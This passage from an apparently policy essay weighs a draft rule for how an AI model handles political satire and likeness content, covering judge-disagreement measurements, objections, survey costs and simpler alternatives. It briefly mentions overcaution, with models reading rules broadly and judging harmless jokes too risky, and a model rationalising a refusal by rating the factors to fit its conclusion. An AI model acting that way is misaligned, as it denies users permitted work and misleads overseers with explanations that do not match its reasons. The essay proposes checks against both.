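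He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured disagreement more formally. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and had five models judge whether real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

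D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

P(y) is the share of judges who reach verdict y. With base-2 logarithms, D is 0 if all five judges agree and about 0.97 if they split three to two, which is close to the maximum of 1 for two possible verdicts.

He and colleagues reduced this disagreement by revising the ambiguous rules and by telling the models how to interpret them, for example narrowly or according to their purpose. Courts and regulators would recognise both methods. Without such guidance, the models tended to read rules broadly. A broad reading of a rule against confusion would catch a lot of harmless comedy, so when the model is unsure about a joke that would do little harm, the draft tells it to fulfil the request. Such instructions help more with some rules than with others, and agreement doesn't prove that the models are right, since five models could all judge a harmless joke too risky.

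### Objections to the rule

**The assistant doesn't know the audience.** A user who wants to amuse six friends and a user who wants to reach six million people can send the same request. The draft rule therefore has the assistant imagine a stranger who sees the work without context. Because this will sometimes put a label on a private joke, the rule uses the mildest response. The drawback is small, but it would be harder to justify if the assistant usually refused instead.

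One objection is that the rule gives credulous people a veto over satire, which is also the worry behind the reasonable-reader test. Measuring net confusion reduces this problem, and considering severity reduces it further, because the rule tolerates a fairly high rate of belief in something harmless. But deadpan satire about plausible events would still be labeled and rewritten more often than under the reasonable-reader test. A company that values this kind of satire highly should offer a label without rewriting the joke.

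**A model could easily rate the factors to fit a conclusion it has already reached.** Beebe found signs that judges do this, and a model inclined to refuse a request could call it realistic, plausible and severe. Developers can make this harder by hiding the politician's name and party from a separate copy of the model and having that copy estimate confusion. The copy would miss anything that depends on who the person is, such as fame, so the developer should compare its estimate with the ordinary one and investigate large gaps. The surveys provide an independent check, which is needed because a model's explanation may sound convincing even when its prediction is wrong.

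**Testing costs too much for small developers.** Patel and colleagues paid participants an average of $12.57 an hour for a survey that took 6 minutes and 41 seconds, or about $1.40 each. At that rate, the 3,600 respondents for one clip would cost about $5,000, and a programme of 50 items about $250,000, before panel fees and staff time. A large AI company can easily afford that. Small developers could use large companies' results if those were published, or test fewer viewer groups and accept wider margins of error.

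A confusion test would allow degrading content that fools nobody, such as a clearly labelled sexual deepfake, so the draft rule does not permit anything that another rule forbids. The developer has to base those other rules on separate grounds, such as consent and dignity, and keep them narrow enough to still allow disrespectful satire.

### Simpler alternatives

A developer might reasonably prefer a rule that takes one sentence to state. The table compares three of them with the draft, using the rain ban and a news-style article that makes the plausible claim that the senator has banned garden hoses:

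| Rule | Rain article | Rain cartoon | Realistic rain video | Garden-hose article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban realistic depictions | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| Require the person's consent | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Always add a label | Label | Label | Label | Label |
| Draft confusion rule | Allow | Allow | Clearer joke and label | Clearer joke or label |

(The consent row assumes that the developer applies the rule to text as well as to images and voices.)

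A ban on realism is easy to apply and would stop the clips that most resemble forged evidence. But it would also stop realistic impressions that make their joke in the first second. Its main weakness is that it doesn't cover text, which was about as convincing as video in the Elizabeth Warren experiment.

Requiring consent is the worst of the three for political satire because it lets politicians block satire of themselves. A developer could still require consent for private individuals and performers.

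The strongest alternative to a confusion-based rule is to always add a label. This requires no prediction about the audience, treats every party alike and takes almost no effort to run. But it marks cartoons nobody could misunderstand, makes deadpan articles less funny and does little once somebody crops the label out. It is also inadequate for the false announcement about polling stations, because half the viewers may never see the label.

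For realistic video and cloned voices, a standard label would often produce the same result as the draft rule with much less work. The draft rule is most useful for text and drawings, where it leaves obvious jokes alone and catches believable ones that most companies' likeness rules miss. A small developer could label all realistic audio and video of public figures, leave cartoons and plainly absurd articles unlabelled, and decline anything that gives voters false instructions. It could then spend its testing budget on believable articles, where a simple rule is most likely to be wrong.
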